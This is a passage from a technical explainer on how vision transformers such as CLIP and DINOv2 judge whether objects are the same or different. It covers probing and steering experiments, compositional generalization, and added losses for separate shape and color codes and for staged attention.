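This network doesn't need a list of known vectors, but its accuracy still depends on the scale of the vectors it compares. If two vectors have sums of 30 and 31, it computes 61 − 10 = 51 and wrongly answers "same". The vectors that Tong and Pehlevan used are centered on zero, and such close matches are rare among them. If all the vectors shared a large common component, the same network would make many more mistakes. Success on new vectors from the training distribution therefore doesn't show that a network can handle arbitrary vectors.

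Rich networks, whose internal representations change substantially during training, need very few examples. Tong and Pehlevan's approximation predicts about 91% accuracy on new vectors after training on three distinct vectors, and about 97% after five. Lazy networks may need a number of vectors that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, so 16 colors could be plenty for a rich network but far too few for a lazy one.

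Similar networks also learned to compare small patterns of black and white squares, and generalized to patterns they had not been trained on. On photographs, where "same" meant in the same category, the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the training images. The best training conditions therefore depend on the task, even in simple networks.

The particular pairs in the training set can matter too. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, study classifiers that learn patterns such as AA versus AB and then receive pairs of symbols absent from training, such as CC. They compare a real training set with an ideal one in which no two examples share a symbol. Symbols that training examples happen to share can push the classifier away from the general rule.

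Such overlaps are common with only 16 symbols. Two AA examples share a symbol 6% of the time, an AA and an AB example 13%, and two AB examples 24%. Guan and Bradic show that two training sets can use every symbol equally often and have the same number of overlaps, yet lead to different accuracy on new symbols, depending on which examples overlap.

Their guarantee doesn't apply directly to CLIP. It covers a transformer in which only the final layer learns, and it assumes that renaming the symbols leaves the similarity between examples unchanged. Colors violate that assumption because orange is more like red than blue is. But the result suggests that balancing how often each object appears, as Lepori and colleagues did, may not be enough to encourage a general comparison.

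Depth can also matter. In Gupta and colleagues' meta-learning experiments, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of all ten shape types, while a two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them.

*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) reports a result similar to CLIP's success with blends, but for more complex relations. The researchers trained four networks, including a vision transformer, to classify rows of three images by rules such as "constant shape". They used 35 rules for training and five others for testing, where the network had to match a sample row to another row that followed the same unfamiliar rule.

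All four networks beat chance. Each rule corresponds to a cloud of internal states, and Shang and colleagues predicted the networks' errors closely from the geometry of these clouds. New rules were easiest to distinguish when their clouds were far apart relative to their size, were spread over many dimensions, and varied little along the line between their centers.

They also found a trade-off in which networks separate the clouds better by squeezing all of them, including the clouds for new rules, into a small subspace that the training rules define. Such a network represents a new relation largely in terms of familiar ones. The loss of dimensions was clearest in a network designed for relational puzzles. In the vision transformer, the number of dimensions rose with training, so the parallel with CLIP is loose.

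### Finding and changing the verdict on a pair

RMTS provides another way to test whether the comparison depends on the objects compared. If the model's judgments of the two pairs are abstract, it should represent "same" in the same way whether the pair consists of red triangles or green stars.

Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to decode the same-or-different judgment for a pair of objects from their tokens. Each probe has one direction for "same" and one for "different", and its output is the label whose direction has the larger dot product with the tokens' state.

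For example, suppose the "same" direction is (2, −1), the "different" direction is (−1, 2), and the state for a pair of red triangles is (3, 1). The score for "same" is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and the score for "different" is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The "same" score is higher, so the probe correctly classifies the pair as "same".

To change the verdict, the researchers added the "different" direction to the state. In the example, this gives (3,1) + (−1,2) = (2,3). The score for "same" falls to 1 and the score for "different" rises to 4, so the probe's verdict becomes "different". As a control, they added the direction the pair already had. In the example, adding "same" gives (5,0), which scores 10 for "same" and −5 for "different", so the verdict stays "same".

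A large enough step would change the probe's reading in any model by arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model's final answer also changes. Suppose the other pair is two green stars. The objects within each pair match, so the model should answer "same". After we change the verdict on the triangles to "different", the two verdicts disagree and the model should answer "different".

The design of the task makes this a fairly strong test. A matching pair is equally common in images labeled "same" and images labeled "different", so a probe can't learn a pair's verdict from the answer for the whole image. Changing a pair's verdict should also turn "same" into "different" in some images and "different" into "same" in others. If the edited pairs are evenly distributed, a direction that just pushed the final answer toward "different" would succeed only about half the time.

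In CLIP, the probe reached its highest accuracy at around layer 5 and stayed accurate through the remaining layers. Adding the opposite direction at layer 5 reliably changed the final answer, but adding it at later layers worked much less often. The control had little effect at any layer.

At layer 5, one direction for "same" and one for "different" work across many pairs of objects. This is the best evidence that CLIP represents the relation separately from the objects.

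The control shows that adding a vector doesn't always change the answer, but it is somewhat lenient. Adding "same" to a matching pair moves the state further from the boundary between the verdicts, so it should do little. Adding random vectors of the same length would also help. The study of activation plateaus uses a stricter comparison, the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen states. This direction resembles a real difference between states but has no intended meaning.

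Adding a direction can also change the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. But they also describe a case where an unnatural state is harmless because the later layers respond only to whether a variable is positive or negative. An extreme value then has the same effect as a normal one of the same sign. A same-different verdict has only two values, so the model might well work this way.

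### Information a model contains and information it uses

After layer 5, the probe can still decode a pair's verdict from its tokens, but changing the verdict in those tokens no longer reliably changes the model's answer. This suggests that the model doesn't use the verdict there.

As with the exchanges of shape and color, one plausible explanation is that the model has already copied the information to other tokens, here those in the other pair or the background. The original would stay readable because later layers may never erase it. If so, the model did use the verdict, but at an earlier stage.

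The later layers might also still use the verdict in a form that the intervention doesn't capture. Several tokens could hold copies of it, and if the intervention changes only some, the others could still determine the answer. Alternatively, the added vector could be too small relative to the state, which usually grows as more layers add to it. The intervention's failure at later layers doesn't prove that the object tokens have become irrelevant.

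High probe accuracy is also a poor predictor of an edit's effect in language models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors in models that answer medical questions. A probe could detect signs of the errors in the models' internal state, but its confidence in a case had no correlation with the effect of steering that case (r = −0.002). About 88% of the isolated signal overlapped with computation that the task required. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the researchers could not use it to fix the errors without disrupting useful processing.

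Successfully changing a verdict shows that the later layers respond to it, but the model might have another way to reach the answer. To test whether the verdict is necessary, researchers would have to remove it at layer 5 and see whether RMTS accuracy falls toward 50%.

*Matching Object or Relation?* includes an experiment of this kind on Gemma-4-26B, a vision-language model. Disabling the three attention heads that most favored relational answers reduced those answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance. But when the model reasoned step by step in text before answering, it scored 100% with the same heads disabled. A component can thus be necessary for only some ways of answering.

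### Solving RMTS without a common verdict

CLIP's result also held in DINOv2, where changing the verdict worked extremely well. It worked much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model. Lepori and colleagues tried halving and doubling the added vector in DINO and the ImageNet model, but neither change helped much. They do not report trying this with MAE.

MAE still scores 93.4% on RMTS, so it must use information about whether each pair matches. It could do this without representing "same" as a single direction. For example, a matching pair of red objects might move the state in one direction and a matching pair of blue objects in another. Later layers could learn to treat both as "same", but no single vector would reliably change the verdict for every pair. MAE might also store the verdict nonlinearly, or in background tokens that the intervention did not change.

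If the model represents its verdict differently for each color, the verdict would probably fail for a new color, but an abstract, nonlinear representation might work. The steering experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so its failure doesn't prove that MAE lacks an abstract representation of sameness.

CLIP and DINOv2 are also the most accurate models on RMTS. Representing "same" and "different" consistently across objects may help them compare the pairs more reliably, but their much larger pretraining sets could also explain their higher accuracy.

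### When each step happens in CLIP

The tests so far give a rough timetable for CLIP B/16. The two columns describe separate models, one fine-tuned on each task.

| Layers | Discrimination | RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Attention is mostly local; some heads link neighboring patches of an object | Attention is mostly local |
| 2–3 | Attention within the object peaks at layer 3; invented shapes and colors work best | Attention within the object peaks at layer 3 |
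| 4 | Attention to the background begins to rise | Attention to the partner is still rising |
| 5 | Exchanging shape or color no longer beats chance | Exchanging shape or color no longer beats chance; attention to the partner peaks; the verdict is readable, and changing it works reliably |
| 6–11 | Attention to the other object peaks at layer 6, then attention to the background at layer 10 | Attention to the other pair peaks, then attention to the background; the verdict stays readable, but changing it is no longer reliable |

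The shift from processing objects to processing relations is clearest in RMTS. At layer 5, editing an object's shape or color stops working, and editing the same-or-different judgment for a pair starts to work reliably. We would expect this if the model had just finished comparing the objects within each pair and was about to compare the pairs. Three different methods agree on the layer, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of any one method.

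The discrimination model is less tidy, since exchanges stop working a layer before attention between the objects peaks. Its stages probably overlap.

CLIP's comparison clearly works for new pairs of familiar objects. It probably also works for new shapes and colors that resemble familiar ones, since it succeeds on sums and averages of the vectors for familiar shapes and colors, and the model is accurate on images with new ones. No evidence shows that the comparison works for arbitrary vectors, but its failure on noise is too ambiguous to rule this out.

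The verdict in RMTS appears more abstract than the comparison that produces it, because one direction works for many pairs. But Lepori and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same 16 shapes and 16 colors. A stronger test would be to learn the "same" and "different" directions from half the colors and use them to change the verdict on pairs in the other colors.

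## Checking whether separate shape and color codes go with better generalization

If a model stores shape and color separately, it should be able to compare purple spirals even if it was trained only on spirals of other colors and purple objects of other shapes. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the six models again on only 32 of the 256 shape-color combinations, so that each shape appeared in two colors. They tested the models on new images of those 32 objects, on the combinations left out of training, and on new shapes and colors.

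This design is good at detecting memorization. A model that relied on a memorized list of 32 matching pairs would score 100% on the seen combinations but 50% on the unseen ones.

The design is worse at detecting a model that compares only one property. Each object from the unseen combinations shares its shape with 13 of the other 223. If the program draws the pairs evenly, a model that compared only shapes would misjudge about 6% of the non-matching pairs and still score about 97.1% on discrimination and 94.3% on RMTS.

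### Accuracy on unseen combinations

| Pretraining | Discrimination, seen | Discrimination, unseen | RMTS, seen | RMTS, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 92.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| None (from scratch) | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

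No model did much worse on unseen combinations in the discrimination task. In RMTS, CLIP's accuracy did not fall and DINOv2's fell by 1.7 points, while the ImageNet model's fell by 8.3 and DINO's by 9.5. MAE scored 85.3% on both sets, so its difficulty seems to be with RMTS in general. The from-scratch model again failed to learn RMTS.

Only CLIP clearly beats the shape-only rule on both tasks. DINOv2 beats it on discrimination, but its 94.7% accuracy on RMTS is about what the rule would score. The exchange experiments suggest that DINOv2 uses both shape and color, though its RMTS accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

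Some of the accuracy figures may be copying errors. Four of the six models have the same discrimination accuracy, to one decimal place, on seen and unseen combinations, and MAE has the same accuracy on both in RMTS. So many exact matches would be surprising if the test sets were separate.

For entirely new shapes and colors, the published figures come from CLIP B/32. After training on 32 combinations, it scored 98.0% on discrimination and 86.2% on RMTS. After training on all 256, it scored 95.8% on discrimination and 90.5% on RMTS. Training on more combinations seems to have helped with RMTS and slightly hurt discrimination, but without repeated training runs it is hard to know whether either difference is real.

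### Limits of the correlation

Lepori and colleagues gave each model a separation score by averaging its best intervention accuracy for shape and its best for color. Models with higher scores were more accurate on all three kinds of test image, in both tasks.

The trend is based on six models for discrimination and five for RMTS, where the researchers left out the from-scratch model. In RMTS, CLIP and DINOv2 have the best-separated codes and the highest accuracy on unseen combinations. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same two models would still take the top two places in both one time in ten. In discrimination, the from-scratch model is almost 19 points below the next model on unseen combinations, so it could account for much of the trend.

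The separation score also partly measures accuracy, because a model that often misjudges ordinary pairs will misjudge many edited ones too, even if its codes are perfectly separate.

Some of the images used to train the interventions contained combinations of shape and color that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. An edit can also create a new combination, for example by giving a triangle a third color. A high score therefore requires some ability to handle new combinations, and Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its correlation with compositional generalization less surprising. These unseen combinations didn't inflate the models' accuracy, because training an intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged.

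Finally, pretraining on many kinds of objects might lead a model both to develop separate shape and color codes and to compare objects better, without the codes causing the improvement.

### Why separate codes should help

Later work gives a clearer reason to expect a connection. Suppose that an object's code is the sum of a color vector and a shape vector. If red is (1,0), blue is (3,0), a triangle is (0,2) and a circle is (0,5), then a red triangle is (1,2), a red circle is (1,5) and a blue triangle is (3,2). We can work out the code for a blue circle without ever seeing one:

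(1,5) + (3,2) − (1,2) = (3,5)

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that if codes add up in this way and the color and shape vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier to identify the color and shape in every unseen combination. With 16 shapes and 16 colors, that means 32 combinations for training and 224 for testing, the same numbers as in the same-different experiment.

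Uselis and colleagues also trained convolutional networks from scratch to see when such codes develop. When the training set covered few combinations, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. Training on a wider range of combinations helped much more. Each property could be decoded from the networks after they had seen about a quarter of the combinations, but their codes became strongly additive only after they had seen more than three quarters.

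The same-different models saw one eighth of the shape-color combinations in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have created the separate codes in CLIP and DINOv2. Pretraining is the more plausible source.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the same researchers studied what generalization requires of the codes. They assumed that a linear classifier trained on some of the combinations classifies all of them correctly, and that training it on a different suitable subset would give the same probabilities. For properties with two values each, they proved that the codes must then be additive, and that changing the color must move the code in a direction at right angles to the one produced by changing the shape.

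An interchange intervention can transfer the whole color difference and none of the shape difference only if the two differences are at right angles. A high intervention score is therefore indirect evidence of the geometry the theorem requires, although later layers may still work correctly when some of the shape difference is transferred too.

Pretrained models only approach the ideal that the theorem describes. Across CLIP, SigLIP (another image-text model) and three generations of DINO, additive codes explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% in a randomly initialized model. The average similarity between directions for different properties, where zero means they are at right angles, was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 without training.

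Uselis and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Models with more additive codes were more accurate on all three main datasets. This agrees with the same-different result and covers many more models, but it is still a correlation across models with different pretraining.

Some evidence comes from changing the architecture. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to name the properties of objects. They also designed a network to favor compositional generalization. It improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard networks and used only 16% more parameters than they did. Giving each property its own subnetwork would have required 600% more parameters.

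Their main result is that accuracy usually fell as test objects shared fewer properties with the nearest training object. When the property values were entirely new, no model generalized properly. CLIP's 98.0% accuracy on new shapes and colors doesn't contradict this, because a model can judge that two colors match without identifying them. CLIP's pretraining data may also have included similar shapes and colors.

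A high decoding score is weaker evidence of separate codes than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that even random features allow accurate linear readout if there are enough of them. In their tests, DINOv3's internal state explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the state. For a randomly initialized model, the positions explained 2% of the variation in the state.

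Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3, DINOv2, CLIP and the other pretrained models they tested lie between a random feature map and a state organized mainly around the chosen properties. They agree with Uselis and colleagues that the structure is real but partial. A property can still be important even if it takes up little of the model's state.

### Why separate codes may not be enough

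Separate codes help only if later layers use them properly. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a spot, given its horizontal and vertical positions as two separate inputs. The training set included every horizontal and every vertical position, but not the combinations that put the spot in the middle of the image.

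When Liang and colleagues asked for a spot in the middle, the networks drew several spots, apparently by overlaying memorized training images. The codes for the two positions became more mixed from layer to layer. Networks generalized much better when the researchers forced them to convert each position into image form separately. Drawing an image is a different task from comparing objects, but the result shows that separate codes in an early layer don't guarantee that a network will handle new combinations correctly.

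In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024), Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a related limit for kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and train only a final linear readout. With two inputs, such a model's answer to a new combination must have the form f₁(a) + f₂(b), where each term depends on one input. A sum of this form can't express sameness, because the scores for red-red and blue-blue add up to the same total as those for red-blue and blue-red. The model therefore can't give positive scores to both "same" pairs and negative scores to both "different" pairs.

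The theorem applies to representations in which red in the first position is no more similar to red in the second position than to blue there. CLIP probably has a common code for red wherever it appears, and fine-tuning also changes its internal layers, so CLIP can avoid the theorem's limit. A common code and a suitable comparison make this possible, but separating color from shape does not provide them.

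### The photorealistic test

DINOv2 is the clearest example of a model that has separate shape and color codes but fails to generalize. For the photorealistic scenes, Lepori and colleagues used 16 three-dimensional objects that varied in shape, texture and color, and they also varied the table's texture and the background. They fine-tuned all six models on the 256 synthetic objects, then tested them on these scenes without further training.

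CLIP scored 93.9%. The ImageNet model scored 53.0%, MAE 52.4%, DINO 50.9%, the from-scratch model 49.9% and DINOv2 48.0%. With 1,024 images, the last five scores are close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance.

CLIP's result is impressive because the scenes are so unlike its fine-tuning images. The objects don't line up with the patch grid, one may partly hide the other, and 11 of the 16 objects look different when rotated. However, the test contains only 16 matching and 16 non-matching pairs of objects, each shown in 32 arrangements, so it tests robustness to new views more than generalization across a wide range of objects. CLIP could also do well by recognizing each object's category, which its training on captions may have encouraged.

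DINOv2 fails to generalize even though its attention shows two stages on the same scenes. Visible stages are therefore not enough for generalization, and neither are separate shape and color codes measured on familiar kinds of images.

DINOv2 might fail because its codes don't carry over to the new scenes. Kutluozen and colleagues saw a partial version of this in DINOv3. They trained a linear readout of positions on one drawing style and tested it on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style but 0.65 across styles. In DINOv2, the codes for two views of the same object might differ too much for the later layers to match them.

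A simpler possibility is that DINOv2's threshold for "same" is too strict for rotated objects in uneven light. It would then answer "different" almost every time and score about 50%, even if its representations of matching objects were still more similar than those of non-matching ones. Separate scores for matching and non-matching pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Pretraining data or training objective?

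Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data produces the stages. The stages are clearest in CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on the most images, and absent in DINO and MAE, which were pretrained on the fewest. Lepori and colleagues also draw on a finding by Raghu and colleagues that the shift from local to global attention tends to appear in models pretrained on more data.

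The comparison between DINO and DINOv2 supports this explanation best, because they have related objectives but differ about a hundredfold in the amount of training data. DINO and MAE also support it, since they have very different objectives but the same amount of data, and neither shows clear stages.

Both comparisons are confounded. DINOv2 also learns to predict the content of hidden patches, which could encourage it to represent objects more carefully. DINO and MAE might lack the stages for different reasons, and CLIP is the only model that learned from captions. Li and colleagues attribute MAE's weak object grouping in photographs to its training objective, not the amount of data. The stages could depend on both the objective and the amount of data, and comparing these six models can't separate their effects.

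Another possibility is that the apparent effect of data quantity is an effect of variety. In the experiments of Uselis and colleagues, adding more images of the same combinations helped little, while adding more varied combinations helped a lot. A collection of 400 million images probably contains many more combinations than one of 1.28 million.

All six models have the same base size, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of model size. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, larger vision-language models generally chose the relational match more often than smaller ones from the same family, but we can infer little from that about how much pretraining data a model needs.

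To separate the effects of pretraining data and training objective, researchers would have to train the same architecture with each objective on the same image collections of several sizes. The comparison should include the photorealistic test, because only CLIP passed it, although CLIP and DINOv2 were both pretrained on well over 100 million images.

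## Training a missing stage into a model

Comparing six models can't show whether separate codes or clear stages cause better generalization, because the models also differ in their pretraining. Lepori and colleagues therefore took the model that lacked both, the vision transformer trained from scratch, and trained new copies with terms added to the training objective, each meant to produce a missing stage. The copies share the same architecture, training recipe and images, so if one generalizes much better than the others, the added term is almost certainly the reason, though it may not have worked in the intended way.

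### A loss for separate codes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which here measures how wrong the same-different answers are. The disentanglement loss adds the errors of two linear probes that predict shape and color from object tokens at layer 3, where attention within objects peaks in CLIP. The shape probe can use only one half of a token's 768 dimensions, and the color probe only the other half. The probes' errors are used to update both the probes and the network, so the network learns to encode shape in one half and color in the other.

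This loss rewards shape information in the shape half but doesn't penalize color information there, so it doesn't require full separation. If the training images contain only 32 kinds of object, a token could store a code for "object 7" in both halves. The shape probe could then learn that object 7 is a triangle, and the color probe that it is red, even though the network has no separate code for either property.

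### A loss for the order of processing

The pipeline loss rewards attention that goes to a particular destination in each layer, roughly following the order in CLIP:

- **layers 3–5:** to the same object
- **layers 6–7:** to the partner
- **layers 8–9:** to the other pair, in RMTS only

Before training, the researchers picked four, six or eight of the twelve heads in each of these layers at random, and only those heads count. The loss is

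average over these layers of (1 − s)

where s is the chosen heads' average attention score for the layer's destination. If the chosen heads in layer 3 have an average within-object score of 0.7, that layer contributes 0.3.

The loss does not specify an exact attention pattern. A token that attends only to itself gets a perfect within-object score, even though it gathers no information from the rest of the object. Lepori and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because CLIP's own within-object heads show several patterns.

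### Either loss helps with discrimination

For these experiments, the training images again contained only 32 of the 256 shape-color combinations. The table includes networks trained with only part of the pipeline loss.

| Added loss | Training | Test | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
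| Pipeline, within objects only | 91.6% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
| Pipeline, between partners only | 93.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |

Both losses raise test accuracy by more than 17 points, but on unseen combinations accuracy falls by 8.5 points with the disentanglement loss and by only 1.6 with the pipeline loss. This is surprising because the pipeline loss does not refer to shape or color. If separate codes make new combinations easy, the disentanglement loss should have had the advantage.

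One explanation is that the disentanglement loss produced codes for whole objects, which the loss permits. Another is that an orderly flow of information matters more for this task than separate codes. Exchanging shape and color inside both networks would help decide between these explanations.

Either half of the pipeline loss alone provides most of the benefit. Encouraging attention within objects raised test accuracy by 12.3 points, although this part of the loss does not directly encourage comparison. The network seems to have learned much of the comparison on its own once it processed each object properly. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in convolutional networks, which easily learned to match objects when each object had its own channel.

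All the test and unseen-combination scores are below the 97% or so that a network could get by comparing shapes alone. So although the losses help, the networks may not be comparing both properties.

### RMTS needs both losses

In RMTS, neither loss was enough by itself. The first four rows show the main results, and the rest show ablations that left out parts of the combination.

| Losses used | Test | Unseen combinations |
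|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Disentanglement | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |
| Both, without attention between partners | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| Both, without attention between pairs | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Both, without attention within objects | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Disentanglement and attention between partners | 85.6% | 68.7% |

The network stays at chance on unseen combinations if either the disentanglement loss or the reward for attention between partners is missing. With both, it reaches 85.6% accuracy on test images, even without the rest of the pipeline loss.

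The smaller differences are less reliable because some results are reported inconsistently. The full combination's test accuracy is 91.4% in the ablation table but 94.1% elsewhere. One of these figures may be a copying error, since the accuracy on unseen combinations is 77.4% in both places. But the results for disentanglement alone also differ, at 49.4% and 50.7% in the ablation table and 54.4% and 54.1% elsewhere, which suggests separate training runs with different outcomes. Differences of up to about five points may therefore mean little.

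By that standard, the reward for attention within objects has no clear effect in RMTS. Removing it from the full combination lowers test accuracy by 3.7 points, but adding it to disentanglement and attention between partners also lowers accuracy, by 2.4 points. The reward may be redundant. A probe can decode an object's shape from one of its four tokens only after attention has combined information from all four, so the disentanglement loss already encourages attention within objects.

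The reward for attention between pairs probably helps with new combinations, since it raised accuracy on them by about eight points in both available comparisons.

Even the full combination falls far short of CLIP, which scored 98.3% on unseen combinations in RMTS. Much of the shortfall could come from errors in judging the individual pairs. If the network judges each pair correctly 87% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get both right or both wrong in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77.4% of images. Comparing the two judgments gives the correct answer in only those images, so the comparison step could be working perfectly. A linear probe could test this by reading the judgment on each pair in images with unseen combinations.

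### Using the results to diagnose a fault

The RMTS results suggest how different faults show up in a network's accuracy. With only the pipeline loss, accuracy reached 66.1% on the training images but stayed at chance on new pictures of the same objects. The network had apparently memorized some training images without learning anything that worked on new ones, as we might expect if it attended to the right places but represented the objects badly.

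The network with only the disentanglement loss scored 53.9% on training images, 54.4% on test images and 54.1% on unseen combinations. It learned very little, but it did about as well on new images as on training images. We might expect this from a network that represents objects well but can't compare them. With thousands of test images, 54.4% is too far above 50% to be luck for that network. But the figures in the ablation table look just like those of a network with no added loss, so accuracy alone can't reliably distinguish a relational fault from a fault in both stages.

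Accuracy on unseen combinations can also be a misleading measure of how well a model separates its codes, because it can drop even when the model's perception is perfect. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to answer questions about scenes of several objects, and gave one network the true properties of every object instead of an image. That network was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on unseen ones fell notably when the training set covered few combinations. Since its input was correct, the fault must have been in how it learned to use the properties.

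A diagnosis therefore needs internal tests, preferably starting with one that doesn't depend on the later layers. For example, we can train a linear probe to read color from the early object tokens of some shapes, then test it on other shapes. An interchange intervention is a less suitable first test because it can fail even when the network's codes are perfect, if the later layers can't compare them. We can also use the probing method of Huang and colleagues to check whether the network attaches each color to the right shape.

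If the codes are good, swapping them shows whether the later layers use them correctly. In RMTS, probing for the same-or-different judgment on each pair then shows how much of the comparison the model completes. The table combines these tests with the accuracy patterns.

| Training, test and unseen-combination accuracy | Internal tests | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| High, high, clearly lower | The color probe fails on new shapes | Perceptual |
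| High, high, clearly lower | The color probe works on new shapes, but exchanging colors doesn't change the answer as predicted | Relational |
| Above chance, chance, chance | The color probe fails on new shapes | Perceptual, with some memorized training images |
| Chance or slightly above on all three | Shape and color are readable, but the verdict on a pair isn't | Relational |
| Chance on all three | Neither the properties nor the verdict is readable | Both, or a training failure with another cause |

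If the same-or-different judgment for each pair can be decoded from the model's activations but the final answer is still wrong, the model probably fails at comparing the pairs. Changing that judgment inside the network would show whether it affects the later layers.

The last step is to train the network with a loss for the stage suspected to be missing and see whether accuracy rises. A second network should get the loss for the other stage as a comparison. This test works better for RMTS than for discrimination, where either loss helped, so an improvement would be weak evidence of which stage was at fault.

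### Did the structure help, or the additional information?

The losses also give the network more information than ordinary training, which supplies only one bit per image, the label "same" or "different". The shape and color labels of two objects from a set of 32 carry up to ten bits, and those of four objects up to twenty. These labels also determine the correct answer. A network might therefore improve because it learned to recognize shapes and colors, whether or not it stored them separately.

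The RMTS results rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the labels alone were enough. A network trained with only the disentanglement loss received all the shape and color labels and remained at or near chance. But the labels might still have been needed, even if dividing the 768 dimensions into two halves was not. A good control would let both probes read all 768 dimensions, which would provide the same labels without encouraging separate codes.

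The pipeline loss uses less revealing information: which patches belong to which object and, in RMTS, which objects form a pair. None of this indicates whether two objects match, and on a white background the object positions are obvious from the pixels anyway. The discrimination result for the pipeline loss is therefore the best evidence that structure itself helps.

It still doesn't show that the order of the stages matters. Networks trained with the order reversed, or with rewards for attention within random groups of patches, would be useful comparisons. If they improved just as much, the benefit might come from a more detailed training signal of almost any kind.

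### A cure need not reveal the cause

Even if the added stages work as intended, the network trained from scratch may have failed for some other reason than lacking them. More images or a higher learning rate might have enabled it to succeed without an additional loss, just as meta-learning enabled the convolutional networks of Gupta and colleagues to succeed without prescribing any stages.

Conclusions about pretrained models are even harder to draw. MAE does well on discrimination without clear stages. DINOv2 has clear stages but fails on the photorealistic scenes, so training the same stages into it might not help.

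The obvious experiment is to add the losses while fine-tuning the pretrained models. If MAE lacks a relational stage, the pipeline loss should improve its RMTS accuracy more than the disentanglement loss does. The experiment should also include a control loss that is equally detailed but unrelated to the two stages, since any additional supervision might help.

Researchers can also change a component that a pretrained model already has. Tartaglini and Lepori disabled heads that follow outlines, and Li and colleagues scrambled the signal that links patches of the same object. *Objects as Addresses* instead redirects a head from one object to another. In an attention head, each patch produces a query, which determines which patches it reads from, and a key, which determines which queries match it. *Objects as Addresses* fits a simple function of position to the average keys in one DINOv2 head.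 This function explains 91% of the variation in the average key across positions. The part of a patch's query that interacts with this function acts roughly as an instruction to read from a certain region.

Editing this request redirects the head toward a different individual in DINOv2 and most of the other models tested. Grouping patches by their requests also separated objects of the same category much better than grouping them by final-layer features (0.615 versus 0.289, where 1 is perfect). If a model separates objects this way but still fails to compare them, it may need a better way to use that grouping.

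### Later attempts to train in attention patterns

Attention in the right places doesn't guarantee a benefit, as results with the pipeline loss alone showed in RMTS. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They gave untrained vision transformers the attention patterns of 20 pretrained models from 11 families, either by copying and freezing the weights that produce attention or by training the new networks to match the patterns. They then trained the networks to classify photographs.

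Attention patterns from seven families, including DINO and MAE, improved a standard network by as much as 13.9 points. Patterns from four others made it worse, by as much as 5.1 points. Those four included CLIP and DINOv2, the two models with the clearest stages in the same-different experiments.

The reason was mostly architectural. CLIP and DINOv2 contain small components that the standard network lacks, such as an additional normalization step in CLIP. When Qin and colleagues added each family's own components to the standard network, with random starting weights, the transferred attention helped for all four families. Without the transferred attention, the components made training from scratch worse. Attention patterns seem to be useful only if the rest of the network can use them. A failed pipeline loss would not prove that a model didn't need stages, since the model might be unable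 to use the particular patterns the loss imposes.

*Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) uses object outlines in an added loss that restricts attention in selected layers to patches of the same object class. The resulting models classified images better, including images unlike those in training, and relied more on shape and less on texture. The loss resembles the within-object part of the pipeline loss, but it groups patches by class, so it would treat two cars as one region. This makes it poorly suited to a task that requires comparing them.

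*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains models using heat maps of the image regions that most affect their output. The loss is the average heat outside the object minus the average heat inside it. For a base-size vision transformer on photographs of pets, the heat map's overlap with the correct region reached 80.2% when the guidance came from human-checked outlines, and 3.2% when it came from CLIP. Accuracy on new images was better or comparable, depending on the setting, so a large change in which regions affect a model's output can have a modest effect on its accuracy.

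These methods all need outlines or a pretrained model to copy. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) avoids both by using losses that make different attention heads focus on distinct image regions without annotations. The trained model became better at outlining objects, discovering them without labels, and retrieving images that contain several objects. Replacing the within-object part of the pipeline loss with such a loss would show whether a same-different model can benefit from the structure without being given object positions.

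### Later attempts to train in object grouping

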